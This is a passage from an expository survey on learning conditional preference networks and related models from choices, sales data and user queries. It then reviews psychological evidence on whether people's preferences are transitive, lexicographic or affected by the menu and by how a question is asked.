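Michael and Papageorgiou, in *An Empirical Investigation of Ceteris Paribus Learnability* (2013), ran the first experiments with this algorithm, which they describe as a reliable and efficient way to learn CP-nets with minimal intrusion on the user. They also introduced a fast way to check whether a preference follows transparently from a learned network, which avoids the difficult search for a chain of flips. For inconsistent data, they suggested choosing the tables from which the most examples follow transparently.

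### Noisy choices

Inconsistent data are common. Allen and colleagues cite a study in which consumers ranked ten kinds of sushi and then rated them a few minutes later. In 68% of cases, the ratings implied a different order from the ranking. People also select the wrong item by accident, choose meals to please a guest, or lose their taste for something.

Allen and colleagues look for the tree-shaped network that best fits such data. Ten two-valued attributes allow about 2.4 trillion of these networks, so their program searches step by step. A network gains a point for each observed choice it implies, loses a point for each it contradicts, and gets nothing for those it neither implies nor contradicts. The program starts with a random network and looks at those that differ from it by one small change to the arrows or one changed table. It moves to the one with the highest score, except on 30%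 of steps, when it picks one at random to avoid getting stuck. It repeats the search from ten starting points.

They tested the program on artificial choosers with 10, 15 or 20 attributes, using 100 comparisons for each chooser and noise rates of 4%, 8% and 16%. On average, the learned networks implied at least 75% as many of the comparisons as the true networks did. The learned networks also usually contradicted fewer comparisons than the true networks did.

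A learned network that contradicts fewer noisy choices than the true one has probably fitted some of the noise, or has left more pairs open. The researchers measured fit on the same comparisons that the program had learned from, so the results don't show how well the networks would predict new choices. When an artificial chooser's true network left a pair open, the comparison usually didn't enter the data, whereas a real person would have picked something.

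Labernia and colleagues use noisy swaps, assuming that a group has an overall CP-net and that the noise comes from differences between its members. Alanazi and colleagues report that the Labernia team's 2017 algorithm processes swaps as they arrive and provably comes close to the group's network. The Labernia team's *Query-based learning of acyclic conditional preference networks from noisy data* also describes a method that asks questions and searches systematically for the attributes that others depend on.

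Liu and colleagues use a statistical test to find parents. Suppose someone picks yellow over black in 80% of swaps between laptops but only 30% of swaps between desktops. If this difference is too large to be due to chance, type is probably a parent of colour. Without such a test, a learner tends to add too many parents, because extra ones never worsen the fit to past choices.

### Choosing the best available option

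People often choose from a whole range of options instead of a pair. Siler (2017), in *Learning Conditional Preference Networks from Optimal Choices*, gives the example of a pizza customer who can pick any combination of toppings in stock. When everything is available, she orders pepperoni and peppers. When the restaurant runs out of pepperoni, she orders mushrooms. Each observation records what she chose and any values that were fixed in advance, such as the lack of pepperoni in the second order.

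A partial order can leave two options unranked even though the chooser always picks one. This isn't a problem for this kind of data, because sweeping through an acyclic network with complete tables always finds a single best outcome. The computer buyer's network doesn't rank every pair of computers, but it still determines the best one if, for example, only black ones are in stock.

Learning also becomes easier, because if an attribute was free to vary, the customer must prefer the value she chose, given the values she chose for its parents. The learner can write this directly into the table, with no either-or conditions. Siler's algorithm otherwise works like that of Dimopoulos and colleagues. It always finds an acyclic network that fits the examples if one exists within the limit on parents, and for a fixed limit it runs in polynomial time.

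Siler tested the algorithm on 100 artificial choosers with ten attributes and at most two parents for each. With the smallest sets of choices, the learned networks were usually no better than random ones at reproducing the chooser's preferences. With 80 choices they came close to the true network, but only if many attributes had been fixed in advance. When each attribute had a 10% probability of being fixed, about 35% of the choices had no restrictions. The chooser picked the same favourite in all of these, so the learner gained nothing after the first one. A restaurant that rarely runs out of anything will therefore learn slowly what its customers would order instead. Because the algorithm requires a perfect fit, it also fails if a customer orders something different for the sake of variety.

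### Learning from sales records

Sales records usually don't show which products were unavailable. Gimenez and Mengin (2024) learn CP-nets from such records in *Learning Conditional Preference Networks: An Approach Based on the Minimum Description Length Principle*. They assume that preferred products sell more often, as Fargier and colleagues did for LP-trees. Their method looks for a network that gives a short description of the products sold.

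They describe each product by a code, which is the smallest set of fixed values for which that product is the best outcome. In the computer buyer's network, the yellow laptop with a writer has an empty code because it is the best computer overall. The code for the black desktop with a writer is just "desktop", because black and the writer are the preferred values for desktops. The code for the yellow desktop with a reader contains all three of its values. The length of a code is therefore the number of attributes whose values are not the preferred ones, given the values of their parents.

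Suppose a shop has sold 45 yellow laptops, 15 black laptops, 30 black desktops and 10 yellow desktops. A network without arrows would make laptop and yellow the preferred values, so the codes would contain "desktop" 40 times and "black" 45 times, for a total length of 85. If colour depends on type, with yellow preferred for laptops and black for desktops, the codes contain "desktop" 40 times and a colour 25 times, totalling 65. If type depends on colour instead, the total is 70. The network with an arrow from type to colour therefore describes the sales best.

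An arrow also makes the network longer to describe, because it adds rows to a table. Under the minimum description length principle, the learner chooses the network that minimizes the total bits needed for the network and the codes. In the example, the arrow adds a few bits to the network but shortens the codes by 20 values. A parent that shortened the codes by only one or two values might not reduce the total, so the learner is less likely to fit chance patterns.

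For a given graph, the learner fills in the tables by counting. The preferred value in each row is the one that sold most often with that row's values of the parents. Finding the best graph is hard, because arrows that each shorten the codes can together form a cycle, and the learner then has to choose which to drop. Gimenez and Mengin prove that minimising the average code length is NP-complete, by showing that it includes the problem of removing the fewest arrows from a graph to eliminate all its cycles. This is the same problem as finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise choices. Their program therefore looks for an approximate solution. It starts with a simple network, such as one without arrows, and repeatedly adds, removes or reverses whichever arrow improves the score most.

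Gimenez and Mengin also derive a bound on the number of sales needed. For n attributes with at most d values and k parents each, the bound is

(2d²ᵏ/ε²) × (ln(1/δ) + k(ln d + ln(n + 1)) + ln 2),

where δ is the accepted probability of failure and ε is the accepted error. (The published formula subtracts ln 2, but the proof shows that it should be added.) The error is the difference in average code length between the learned network and the best one, divided by the number of attributes. For 48 two-valued attributes, two parents, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the bound is about 41,000 sales. Doubling the number of attributes adds only about 11%, but allowing a third parent raises the bound to about 223,000.

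An error of 0.1 is quite large, since with 48 attributes it allows codes to be 4.8 values longer than necessary on average. The bound also applies only to how briefly the network describes future sales. The proof doesn't use the assumption that preferred products sell more, so it can't guarantee that the network matches buyers' preferences.

### Tests on car sales

Gimenez and Mengin tested the method on three sales histories from Renault, each covering one car model over 12 months. The program learned from 80% of the sales, then recommended values for the remaining cars one attribute at a time, as in the LP-tree tests by Fargier and colleagues. The table shows how often the recommendation matched the car sold.

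| History | Attributes | Sales | One CP-net | CP-net converted from a Bayesian network | Three CP-nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 48 | 27,088 | 84.7% | 84.8% | 88.4% |
| Medium | 44 | 14,786 | 87.2% | 87.1% | 88.9% |
| Big | 87 | 17,715 | 91.1% | 90.1% | 92.8% |

For the last column, the program learned a separate network for each of three groups of similar cars, as in the LP-tree tests. To make a recommendation, it used the network that gave the completed car the shortest code. When it picked one of the three networks at random, accuracy fell to between 63% and 75%.

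CP-nets were more accurate than LP-trees, with and without groups. Gimenez and Mengin attribute this mainly to the LP-trees' strong assumption that buyers' preferences are lexicographic. But the most flexible LP-trees in the earlier tests reached 88.0% on the small history, so CP-nets seem to be only slightly better than those.

Bayesian networks were more accurate than CP-nets on the small and medium histories, where they came close to the estimated upper limit on accuracy. A Bayesian network has a similar graph, but its tables contain probabilities instead of preferences, so it models only which features sell together. Bayesian networks were also up to about 100 times slower, and on the big history they did not finish within 72 hours, whereas the CP-nets took at most 3 milliseconds per recommendation. Gimenez and Mengin think the timeout was mostly due to the software library they used,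 which offered only one method of calculation.

### Do people buy what they prefer?

These tests don't show whether preferred cars sell more. Gimenez and Mengin acknowledge that advertising, special offers and shortages also affect sales. These influences affected both the cars used for learning and those used for testing, because both came from the same 12 months of sales. A program that had learned only what Renault advertised and had in stock could therefore also have made accurate recommendations. The results for Bayesian networks are consistent with this, since converting a model of sales frequencies into a CP-net worked about as well as learning the CP-net directly.

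A shortage could change what is learned from the computer shop's sales. Suppose that yellow laptops run out for a while and 15 customers who wanted one buy a black desktop instead. The shop now sells 30 yellow laptops, 15 black laptops, 45 black desktops and 10 yellow desktops. Nobody's preferences have changed, but the learned network now ranks a black desktop first instead of a yellow laptop. The arrow has also reversed, because the codes have a total length of 65 if type depends on colour, compared with 70 if colour depends on type.

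More sales under the same conditions would not correct these mistakes. The assumption would hold if shortages and promotions only added random noise that left the order of popularity unchanged, but they often favour particular products for months. To test the assumption, researchers would need to compare periods or dealers with different stock and offers, or record what was available at each sale, as Siler's method requires. A recommender meant only to save buyers time does not need this test if conditions stay the same, because it only has to predict the next purchase.

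Asking buyers directly would also help. Gimenez and Mengin note that dependencies have a fixed direction in a CP-net but not in a Bayesian network. When Bigot and colleagues convert Bayesian networks into CP-nets, they therefore find the direction of the dependencies by asking the user to compare pairs of options.

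## How much does it help to ask the chooser questions?

For ten two-valued attributes with at most two parents each, about 1,250 random swaps are enough to predict 95% of a chooser's preferences between swaps. A learner that can also ask questions needs far less data. Koriche and Zanuttini's method identifies the chooser's network exactly from at most 52 corrections and 68 answers to direct questions, if she makes no mistakes.

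### Direct questions and corrections

The method uses two kinds of query that the computer scientist Dana Angluin introduced in 1988. In a membership query, the learner picks two outcomes and asks whether the chooser prefers the first to the second. If the chooser might have no preference between them, "no" is ambiguous, so the learner also has to ask whether she prefers the second to the first.

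In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete network, and the chooser either confirms it or gives a comparison that the network gets wrong. Few people could check all the tables of a network, but Koriche and Zanuttini suggest two practical substitutes. The learner can search a stored record of choices for one that contradicts the network, or it can use the network to make recommendations until the chooser picks something else.

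Alanazi and colleagues doubt that recommendations can replace equivalence queries. A recommender only guesses which option is best, whereas an equivalence query tests the network on every pair of options. For example, if Susan's robot is wrong about which shirt goes with white trousers, she won't correct it as long as her black trousers are clean, because she'll wear those instead.

### Why corrections are not enough

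Koriche and Zanuttini prove that corrections alone are not enough to learn complete acyclic networks efficiently, even if every correction is a swap. Their proof uses an adversary who answers truthfully but always gives the least informative correction available.

Suppose a product has 1,024 attributes, which are its colour and 1,023 optional features. A buyer wants each of ten particular features. She prefers red to blue if the product has all ten, and blue to red otherwise. The learner knows all this except which ten features matter, so there are about 3.3 × 10²³ possible sets of ten to consider.

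If the learner proposes a network that never ranks red above blue, the adversary replies that the buyer prefers red for a product with every feature. This is true whichever ten features matter, so the learner rules out nothing. If the network ranks red first in some row, the adversary picks a product with only the features that row requires and replies that the buyer prefers blue for it. This rules out only the sets of ten features that the product contains. Even if the learner proposes a table with 20 parents and a million rows, the product has at most 20 features, so the correction rules out at most 184,756 sets. The learner may therefore need about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ corrections.

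### Finding a parent by binary search

Direct questions let the learner test features in groups. Koriche and Zanuttini illustrate their algorithm with a robot that chooses Susan's outfits for ceremonies. Her wardrobe has six attributes, in this order: coat, hat, jacket, trousers, shirt and shoes. Only the jacket, trousers and shirt matter to her, but the robot doesn't know that. Before each ceremony, it picks the best outfit according to its current network, choosing arbitrarily where it has no rule. Susan is in a hurry, so she changes at most one item. The robot may ask her a few questions the next morning.

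Suppose the robot has already learned that she prefers a black jacket to a white one.

1. The white trousers are in the wash. The robot picks a black jacket, black trousers and a white shirt, and Susan changes the shirt to red. The robot adds the rule "red shirt over white" and stores the outfit she wore as evidence for it.
2. Before the next ceremony, the black trousers are in the wash. The robot picks a black jacket, white trousers and, by its new rule, a red shirt. Susan changes the shirt to white.
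3. The rule was right for the stored outfit but wrong for the new one, so the shirt must have a parent among the items that differ between them. The robot combines the coat, hat and jacket from the stored outfit with the trousers and shoes from the new one, and asks whether Susan would prefer a red shirt with these. She says no, so the search continues with the items that still come from the new outfit.
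4. The robot asks the same question again, this time with the trousers from the stored outfit as well. Susan says yes. Only the trousers have changed since the last question, so they must be a parent of the shirt.
5. The robot replaces its rule with two: a red shirt with black trousers, and a white shirt with white trousers.

These rules are still wrong when the jacket is white. If the robot later picks a white jacket, black trousers and a red shirt, Susan changes the shirt to white. The robot then runs a second search and finds, after three questions, that her choice of shirt also depends on the jacket. It looks up the jacket's colour in the stored outfits and adds it to the existing shirt rules. Susan's next two corrections supply the missing rules, one for the trousers and one for the shirt when the jacket and trousers are both white. In total, she makes six corrections and answers five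 questions.

In general, the algorithm needs at most |N| + 1 equivalence queries and e⌈log₂ n⌉ membership queries, where n is the number of attributes, e is the number of arrows in the chooser's network, and |N| is the number of rows plus arrows. Each correction reveals at least one new row or arrow, and the extra equivalence query confirms the final network. Each search finds one arrow, and each membership query halves the list of candidates. Susan's network has six rows and two arrows, so the limits are 9 equivalence queries and 6 membership queries. The buyer with ten important features has 1,034 rows and ten arrows, so 1,045 equivalence queries and 100 membership queries are enough, compared with 1.8 × 10¹⁸ corrections.

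Attributes that don't matter to the chooser add little to these limits. If 6,000 attributes described Susan's outfits instead of six, the limit on membership queries would rise only from 6 to 26, and the limit on equivalence queries would stay the same. This is useful because, as Koriche and Zanuttini note, recommender systems may describe products with thousands of attributes, only a few of which affect anyone's preferences.

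### Why random swaps can be enough

The negative result is consistent with the finding of Dimopoulos and colleagues that random swaps are enough to learn acyclic networks efficiently, because their finding assumes a fixed limit on the number of parents. Their algorithm's running time grows as n, the number of attributes, raised to the power of that limit. In the negative result, the number of parents is log₂ n, or ten for 1,024 attributes and twenty for about a million, so no fixed limit covers every case.

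With a fixed limit on the number of parents, a learner can learn from corrections alone, as long as they are swaps. Suppose it always proposes a network that fits every correction so far. Each new correction shows that one attribute has the wrong parents or the wrong table, and the learner never proposes that combination again. With ten attributes and at most two parents each, every attribute has 380 possible combinations, of which one is right, so the learner needs at most 3,790 corrections. This number grows only polynomially with n, but it is far more than the 52 corrections and 68 questions needed when the learner can also ask questions.

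The two results also differ in how accurate the learner must be. A learner that sees random swaps is allowed a small share of errors, while the negative result is about learning the exact network. If each feature is equally likely to be present or absent, the buyer prefers red for only about one product in 1,024, so a learner that always predicts blue will rarely be wrong about colour, even though it hasn't identified any of the ten features.

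The restriction to swaps also matters. Koriche and Zanuttini prove that corrections alone fail if a correction can be any pair of outcomes, even when no attribute has more than one parent. Their proof uses choosers who care about each attribute in a chain only if the one before it has its preferred value. With 20 attributes, an adversary can give corrections that each rule out at most one in 184,756 of the possible chains. If the learner can also ask membership queries, 21 equivalence queries and 175 membership queries are enough.

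### Learning from direct questions alone

Alanazi and colleagues don't use equivalence queries. Their simplest algorithm learns networks in which each attribute has at most one parent. If the attributes have two values, it asks two questions about each attribute, one with all the other attributes at their first value and one with them all at their second. The two questions therefore cover both values of any possible parent. If the answers agree, the attribute has no parent. If they differ, a binary search finds the parent. For ten attributes, this takes at most 56 questions.

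Alanazi and colleagues calculate the teaching dimension of these networks to see how close this is to the minimum. Suppose a teacher knows the chooser's network and picks examples that rule out every other network in the class. The teaching dimension is the smallest number of examples the teacher needs for the network that is hardest to teach. A learner that asks questions needs at least that many questions for the same network, because by the time it is certain of the network, its questions and answers would also work as a teacher's examples.

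For networks of n attributes with at most one parent each, the teaching dimension is 2n. One example per attribute isn't enough because it doesn't show whether the preference reverses when another attribute changes. If the chooser may have no preference in some rows, the teaching dimension doubles to 4n because the teacher has to show both orders of each pair.

When an attribute can have any number of parents, the simplest preferences take the most examples to confirm. If someone always prefers the same value of each of ten attributes, a teacher has to show all 5,120 swaps to prove it, because any swap left out might be an exception. For a network with as many arrows as possible, 1,023 examples are enough.

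The learner needs fewer questions if the number of parents is limited. If the limit is two, it needs a list of situations in which every pair of the other attributes takes all four combinations of values. Four situations are enough for three other attributes, instead of eight, and six are enough for five, as in Susan's wardrobe. Susan has no preference about some items, so Alanazi and colleagues' general algorithm would have to ask each question in both orders. That makes 72 questions, twelve for each attribute, before it searches for the parents. The robot needed only five questions with corrections, but without them it has to ask about her coat, hat and shoes to find out that she doesn't care about them.

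Alanazi and colleagues also correct a mistake in the analysis of Koriche and Zanuttini's algorithm. By a general theorem, any learner needs a worst-case number of queries, counting both kinds, of at least 0.415 times the VC dimension. Koriche and Zanuttini used this to argue that their algorithm was close to optimal, but their lower bound on the VC dimension is too high when attributes can have many parents. For ten attributes with up to nine parents, it gives 2,465, but the true value is 1,023. The error seems to come from assuming more table rows than an acyclic network can have. With the correct value, the algorithm needs at most about 2.4 times the theoretical minimum number of queries, plus the queries needed to find the parents.

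### Missing and wrong answers

These guarantees assume that the chooser answers every question correctly. Alanazi and colleagues also study a chooser who answers "I don't know" to some questions, and one who answers some wrongly. In both cases the chooser would give the same answer if asked again, so repeating a question doesn't help.

If every swap that a row decides goes unanswered, no learner can fill in that row. With ten attributes and two parents, a row decides 128 swaps. With nine parents it decides only one, so a single missing answer can make the network impossible to identify.

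If the bad answers are more spread out, the learner can work around them by asking about similar swaps. If Susan doesn't answer a question about shirts, the robot can ask it again several times, changing a different one of the other items in the outfit each time. Most of these items aren't parents of the shirt, so the majority of the answers should match the missing one. With ten attributes and at most two parents, each swap has nine of these similar swaps, or neighbours. The method is guaranteed to work if at most four of each swap's nine neighbours go unanswered, or if at most one gets a wrong answer. But to protect itself against wrong answers, the learner has to replace every question with nine others.

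This guarantee is of little use if the mistakes have a common cause. A computer buyer who thinks a read-only drive can also write discs will answer questions about drives wrongly whatever the computer's colour or type, so the majority answer will be wrong.

Other research on preference queries makes different assumptions about errors. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility Functions* (2026) fits utility functions to answers about pairs and assumes those answers contain no errors. It also describes a 2013 method by Bertsimas and O'Hair that allows a limited number of inconsistent answers. In *Query-based learning of acyclic conditional preference networks from contradictory preferences*, Labernia, Yger and colleagues (2018) design an algorithm for answers that contradict each other because they come from several users.

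### Asking about whole options

In *Learning CP-net Preferences Online from User Queries* (2013), Guerin, Allen and Goldsmith let their program ask about pairs of options that differ in several attributes, because they think this better reflects how people make decisions. The program first asks a general question about each attribute, such as whether a guitar buyer usually prefers gold or red, and uses the answers to build a network without arrows.

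The program then asks the buyer to compare random pairs of guitars and looks for arrows that explain her answers. For each attribute, it first tries to fit the answers with no parents, then one, then two, up to a limit. It accepts a set of parents if some table fits all the answers so far and enough of those answers involve the attribute. In one example, it finds that the buyer prefers gold unless the guitar is a light Fender, in which case she prefers red. If it finds no suitable parents for an attribute, it keeps the answer to the general question, so it always produces a network.

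Guerin and colleagues tested the program on simulated choosers whose preferences came from random networks. They compared each learned network with the true one on the pairs that the true network ranked. The table shows the results for networks with as many arrows as attributes.

| Attributes | Answers required per attribute | Same order | Opposite order | Left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 94% | 4% | 2% |
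| 12 | 10 | 65% | 2% | 34% |
| 12 | 20 | 42% | 1% | 58% |

The learned networks rarely contradicted the true ones, but they left many more pairs undecided when there were more attributes. This is partly because the researchers compared outcomes with a quick test, which can miss preferences that follow from a network. Between 8 and 14 answers per attribute often worked best. Guerin and colleagues think the program overfits when it requires more, which is surprising, since extra data usually reduces overfitting. Another possible explanation is that a set of parents has to fit every answer, so the program may choose larger sets when it requires more answers, and the quick test can rank fewer pairs in a network with many arrows.

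The simulated choosers always answered the general questions with the value they preferred in most rows of the table. A real guitar buyer might instead answer based on the guitars she sees most often, or on her favourite one.

### What the questions demand of people

Swaps are easier to judge than most other pairs. Alanazi and colleagues point out that a buyer may struggle to choose between two laptops if each has a good feature the other lacks, but can probably choose easily if they differ in only one feature. *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* (2026) uses questions about a single option, asking people whether they would accept a particular lottery over outcomes, because their full utilities may be costly, sensitive or difficult to obtain.

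But an easy comparison can still be unrealistic. Binary search creates its questions by mixing two outcomes, so the robot may ask Susan about a coat from one evening with shoes from another. In a car showroom, the same method might produce a question about a convertible with a roof rack. The buyer can only guess which colour she would want for such a car, and she might choose differently in practice.

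The learner could avoid asking about combinations that don't exist, but then it may be unable to tell which of two attributes is the parent. If every car with a large engine also has wide tyres, no realistic swap can show which of the two affects the buyer's choice of colour. This uncertainty doesn't affect predictions about the cars now on sale, but it will affect predictions if the manufacturer starts offering the features separately.

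Even perfect answers about swaps can't show how someone trades one attribute against another. To predict choices that involve such trade-offs, the learner has to ask about pairs in which each option has some advantage over the other, and people find those comparisons hardest.

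## Do people choose in the way these models assume?

The methods described so far assume that a person's choices come from one fixed preference relation, perhaps with some errors. Rankings, LP-trees and acyclic CP-nets also exclude circular preferences. Psychologists, economists and market researchers have tested these assumptions for decades and found few people with clearly circular preferences, but many whose choices change with the options offered, the wording of the question or from one day to the next.

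### Circular choices

The best-known evidence of circular choices comes from *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969). Tversky tested whether people follow the rule described earlier, in which a chooser ignores small differences on the more important attribute. He had students compare five gambles. The first paid $5.00 with a chance of 7 in 24. Each of the others paid 25 cents less than the one before but was slightly more likely to win, so the fifth paid $4.00 with a chance of 11 in 24. The students saw the chances only as black sectors on a disc, which made the small differences hard to judge. Tversky expected some of them to choose the larger payoff when comparing neighbouring gambles, but the better chance when comparing the first with the last.

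Eight of 18 Harvard undergraduates showed this pattern in a preliminary session. Tversky then tested those eight over five weeks, and each student chose 20 times between the gambles in each of the ten pairs. One student chose the first gamble over the second 75% of the time, the second over the third 85%, the third over the fourth 80% and the fourth over the fifth 85%. But he chose the fifth over the first 85% of the time. Tversky counted an option as preferred if the student chose it more than half the time. By his statistical test, five of the eight had circular preferences.

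Tversky had picked both the gambles and the students to produce circular choices, so his experiment shows that such choices can happen but doesn't measure how common they are. The circular pattern also depended on the gambles. Among 36 other students, 13 showed it with the original gambles, but only 6 did when Tversky doubled the differences in probability.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that a circle in majority choices does not imply a circle in preferences. They describe a professor who meets a student three times a week, always at the place nearest to where she has just taught. On Mondays her order is alumni centre, library, coffee shop. On Wednesdays it is library, coffee shop, alumni centre, and on Fridays coffee shop, alumni centre, library. Although she has a proper ranking every day, over the term she chooses the alumni centre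 over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test a weaker assumption, that a person has some ranking on each occasion but not always the same one. This still limits the choices. If someone ranks A over B on 90% of occasions and B over C on 90%, both must hold on at least 80%, and on all of those she also ranks A over C. In general,

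P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

For the professor, the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, just within the limit. For Tversky's student, the first, third and fifth gambles give 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15, which exceeds it. But with only 20 choices per pair, chance could easily produce an excess of this size. Only one of Tversky's eight students exceeded the limit by a statistically significant amount at the 5% level.

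The researchers also reanalysed 107 data sets that pooled the choices of many people, and found significant violations in four, about as many as chance alone would produce. They then repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 students they had not screened, using three sets of gambles. Two of the resulting 54 data sets broke the limit significantly, and both came from the same student.

However, some circular preferences pass this test. Someone who followed one circle half the time and the reverse circle the other half would choose each option in a pair 50% of the time, well within the limit. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a mixture of circular preferences might also fit their data. They also assume that people draw a new ranking for every choice. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) contrasts this with the alternative that preferences hold steady through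 a block of questions and errors cause the variation.

Later work has found more circles. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reviews Bayesian analyses of Tversky's data and four replications. The analyses found strong evidence against varying rankings for three of Tversky's eight students and about a quarter of the participants in the replications. One replication had also selected participants who seemed prone to circles, so the share in the general population is probably lower. The replication record is disputed. Ranyard and colleagues list five replications that reproduced Tversky's basic finding, while *Risky decision making* lists three that did not.

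*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses response times to separate circular preferences from errors. People usually choose more slowly and make more errors when they like both options almost equally. If errors caused the circles, most circles should include at least one slow choice. In two existing experiments on gambles, 54% and 90% of the circles in majority choices contained only fast choices. These circles could still come from people like the professor, who might choose quickly every day. The researchers therefore also developed a stricter test that combines response times with choice frequencies, and it still finds circles that they say no model with transitive preferences and noise can explain. The test assumes that stronger preferences lead to faster choices.

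Circles seem to matter less outside experiments designed to produce them. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) examines household purchases that violate the revealed-preference tests and finds that, on average, only 7.7% of the violations depend on transitivity. The rest are direct contradictions between two purchases, like those in the coffee and tea example. In an experiment on choice under uncertainty, *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) finds that most subjects came close to fitting a single ranking, and that only a minority had circles without a direct contradiction.

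In *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025), 76 people compared ways of dividing a public budget. Within each group of options, 91% of participants made no circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. This is a weak test, because even random answers about three options avoid a circle three times out of four. A simple model of the participants' preferences also implied that they would keep the same order when the researchers applied the same transformation to the options at three different strengths, but only 34% did.

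A learner that assumes transitivity will therefore be roughly right about most people. Assuming that the same ranking lies behind every choice is riskier.

### Choosing by one attribute at a time

Lexicographic models also rule out trade-offs between attributes. In 1972 Tversky proposed a related rule called elimination by aspects. The chooser picks a feature at random, with important features more likely to come up, drops every option that lacks it, and repeats until one option is left. Someone looking for a flat might first drop those without a balcony and then those above a certain rent. On another day she might start with the rent and end up with a different flat. An LP-tree can represent either order, but not a chooser who switches between them.

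Take-the-best, the rule for quick judgements described earlier, is lexicographic with a fixed order. In 2000 the psychologist Arndt Bröder reported four experiments with a total of 210 participants. The rule described up to 28% of participants in one experiment and 53% in another, and more people used it when they had to pay for information. The experiments tested judgements of fact rather than preferences, but they suggest that the same person may choose lexicographically when they have to pay for information and weigh attributes against each other when they don't.

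Consumer research has found similar results. In their 2007 paper, Kohli and Jedidi studied preferences between personal computers. Only one in five of their subjects followed a standard lexicographic rule, but two thirds followed either that rule or one of the looser variants they introduced. In the same year, Michael Yee and colleagues analysed rankings of smartphones by 339 people and of computers by 201. Their lexicographic model ordered individual features, such as a particular brand or price, instead of whole attributes. For most people, it predicted new choices at least as well as models that add up weighted features.

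These results support lexicographic models for some buyers, but not the strictest kind, which ranks whole attributes in a single order of importance. As explained earlier, a weighted sum can reproduce any lexicographic order over a finite list of products, so a lexicographic model's good predictions don't show that people consider attributes one by one.

Lexicographic models fit choices between gambles less well. Birnbaum (2010) tested the family of rules that includes the one behind Tversky's gambles, and found that few people's choices were compatible with any of them. The most common patterns fitted a model in which people weigh all the possible outcomes of a gamble.

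Another source of evidence is discrete choice experiments, surveys that ask people to choose repeatedly between options described by a few attributes, such as clinics with different waiting times and costs. Some respondents always choose the option that is better on one attribute, such as the shorter wait. Researchers call this a dominant preference, and Goswami and colleagues point out that it is easy to confuse with a lexicographic one. If the waiting times were equal, a patient with a lexicographic preference would compare costs, while a patient with a strictly dominant preference would not care about cost at all, so only pairs with equal waiting times can show the difference.

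The patient might also always choose the shorter wait even though she does trade off waiting time against cost. The survey may never have offered her a large enough saving. If she would wait an extra week only if it saved her at least $50, but the survey offers at most $30 per week, she will always choose the shorter wait. Or she may have got tired. Looking at one attribute is a quick way to finish a long survey, and Bröder's finding on the cost of information makes this plausible. Researchers could test for tiredness by checking whether such answers become more common towards the end of a survey or when options have more attributes.

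Some health researchers have deleted answers that look lexicographic. Goswami and colleagues question this practice, and Emily Lancsar and Jordan Louviere argued in 2006 against deleting seemingly irrational answers. Deletion removes the shortcuts, but it also removes people who really care most about one attribute, so trade-offs look more common in the remaining data than they are.

### When the menu changes the choice

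Rankings and CP-nets assume that the other options on the menu don't affect which of two options a person prefers. Luce's rule assumes that the other options don't affect the odds of choosing one of the two over the other. This is the independence condition described earlier, and three well-known effects violate it.

The first is the similarity effect, in which a new option takes more than its share from the options most like it, as the duplicate yellow laptop did earlier. Elimination by aspects explains this by having the chooser first pick a feature that separates laptops from desktops, with an even chance of keeping either, and then, if the laptops remain, pick between the two identical ones. A population of buyers who each have a fixed ranking would produce the same shares, so this effect is a problem for Luce's rule but not for rankings.

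In the compromise effect, people choose an option more often when a new one makes it the middle choice. In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two Minolta cameras priced at about $170 and $240, and half chose each. Another group could also choose a $470 model, and 21% did. By Luce's rule, the other two cameras should have split the remaining 79% equally. Instead, 22% of the group chose the cheapest camera and 57% the middle one.

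Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported the attraction effect in 1982. Adding an option that is clearly worse than one existing option, but not the other, makes people more likely to choose the option it is worse than. Simonson and Tversky offered people a choice between $6 and an elegant pen, and 36% took the pen. When they added a less attractive pen, only 2% chose it, but the share choosing the elegant pen rose to 46%. Under Luce's rule, that share would have fallen slightly, to about 35%.

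Fixed rankings cannot explain these last two results, even if they differ from person to person. Anyone who ranks the elegant pen first among the three options must also rank it above the $6, so adding the second pen can't increase the number of people who choose the elegant one. The same is true if each person's ranking varies from day to day, as Regenwetter and colleagues suppose, because the menu does not affect which ranking a person has that day. Elimination by aspects can't explain the results either, because under that model adding an option can reduce an existing option's share but never increase it.

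The attraction effect may be less common outside the laboratory. In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported that it appeared mainly when numbers described the options and usually disappeared when people saw pictures of the products or tried them. Choices people make from tables of specifications would therefore be more likely to show a learner the effect than choices they make in a shop.

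Choices can depend on the menu without being mistakes. In 1993 the economist Amartya Sen argued that we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without knowing what the chooser is trying to do. Erna, the dinner guest mentioned earlier, leaves the last apple because taking it would be rude. Sen also describes someone who likes cake but doesn't want to appear greedy, and so always takes the second-largest slice. Offered a small slice and a medium one, he takes the small one, but if there is also a large one, he follows the same rule and takes the medium one.

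People can also learn from the menu itself. In another of Sen's examples, a woman would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea at his home, but she declines if he offers a choice between tea and cocaine, because she has learned something about him from the offer. The camera buyers may have reasoned similarly. Someone who knows little about cameras might take the range of models as a sign of what most people need, and so see the middle one as a safe choice.

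In all these cases, the description of the options leaves out something that matters to the chooser. A learner could add it as an attribute, such as whether an apple is the last one in the bowl. Erna's choices would then fit a ranking that puts an apple above nothing unless it is the last one. But the learner has to know which attribute to add, and a record of only what she took does not show how many apples were left.

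### Preferences that depend on the question

If a person has one ranking, it should not matter how a learner asks about it. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic compared two ways of asking about the same pairs of gambles. One gamble in each pair was nearly safe, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other had a larger prize but a smaller chance of winning it, such as a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. These two examples are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94.

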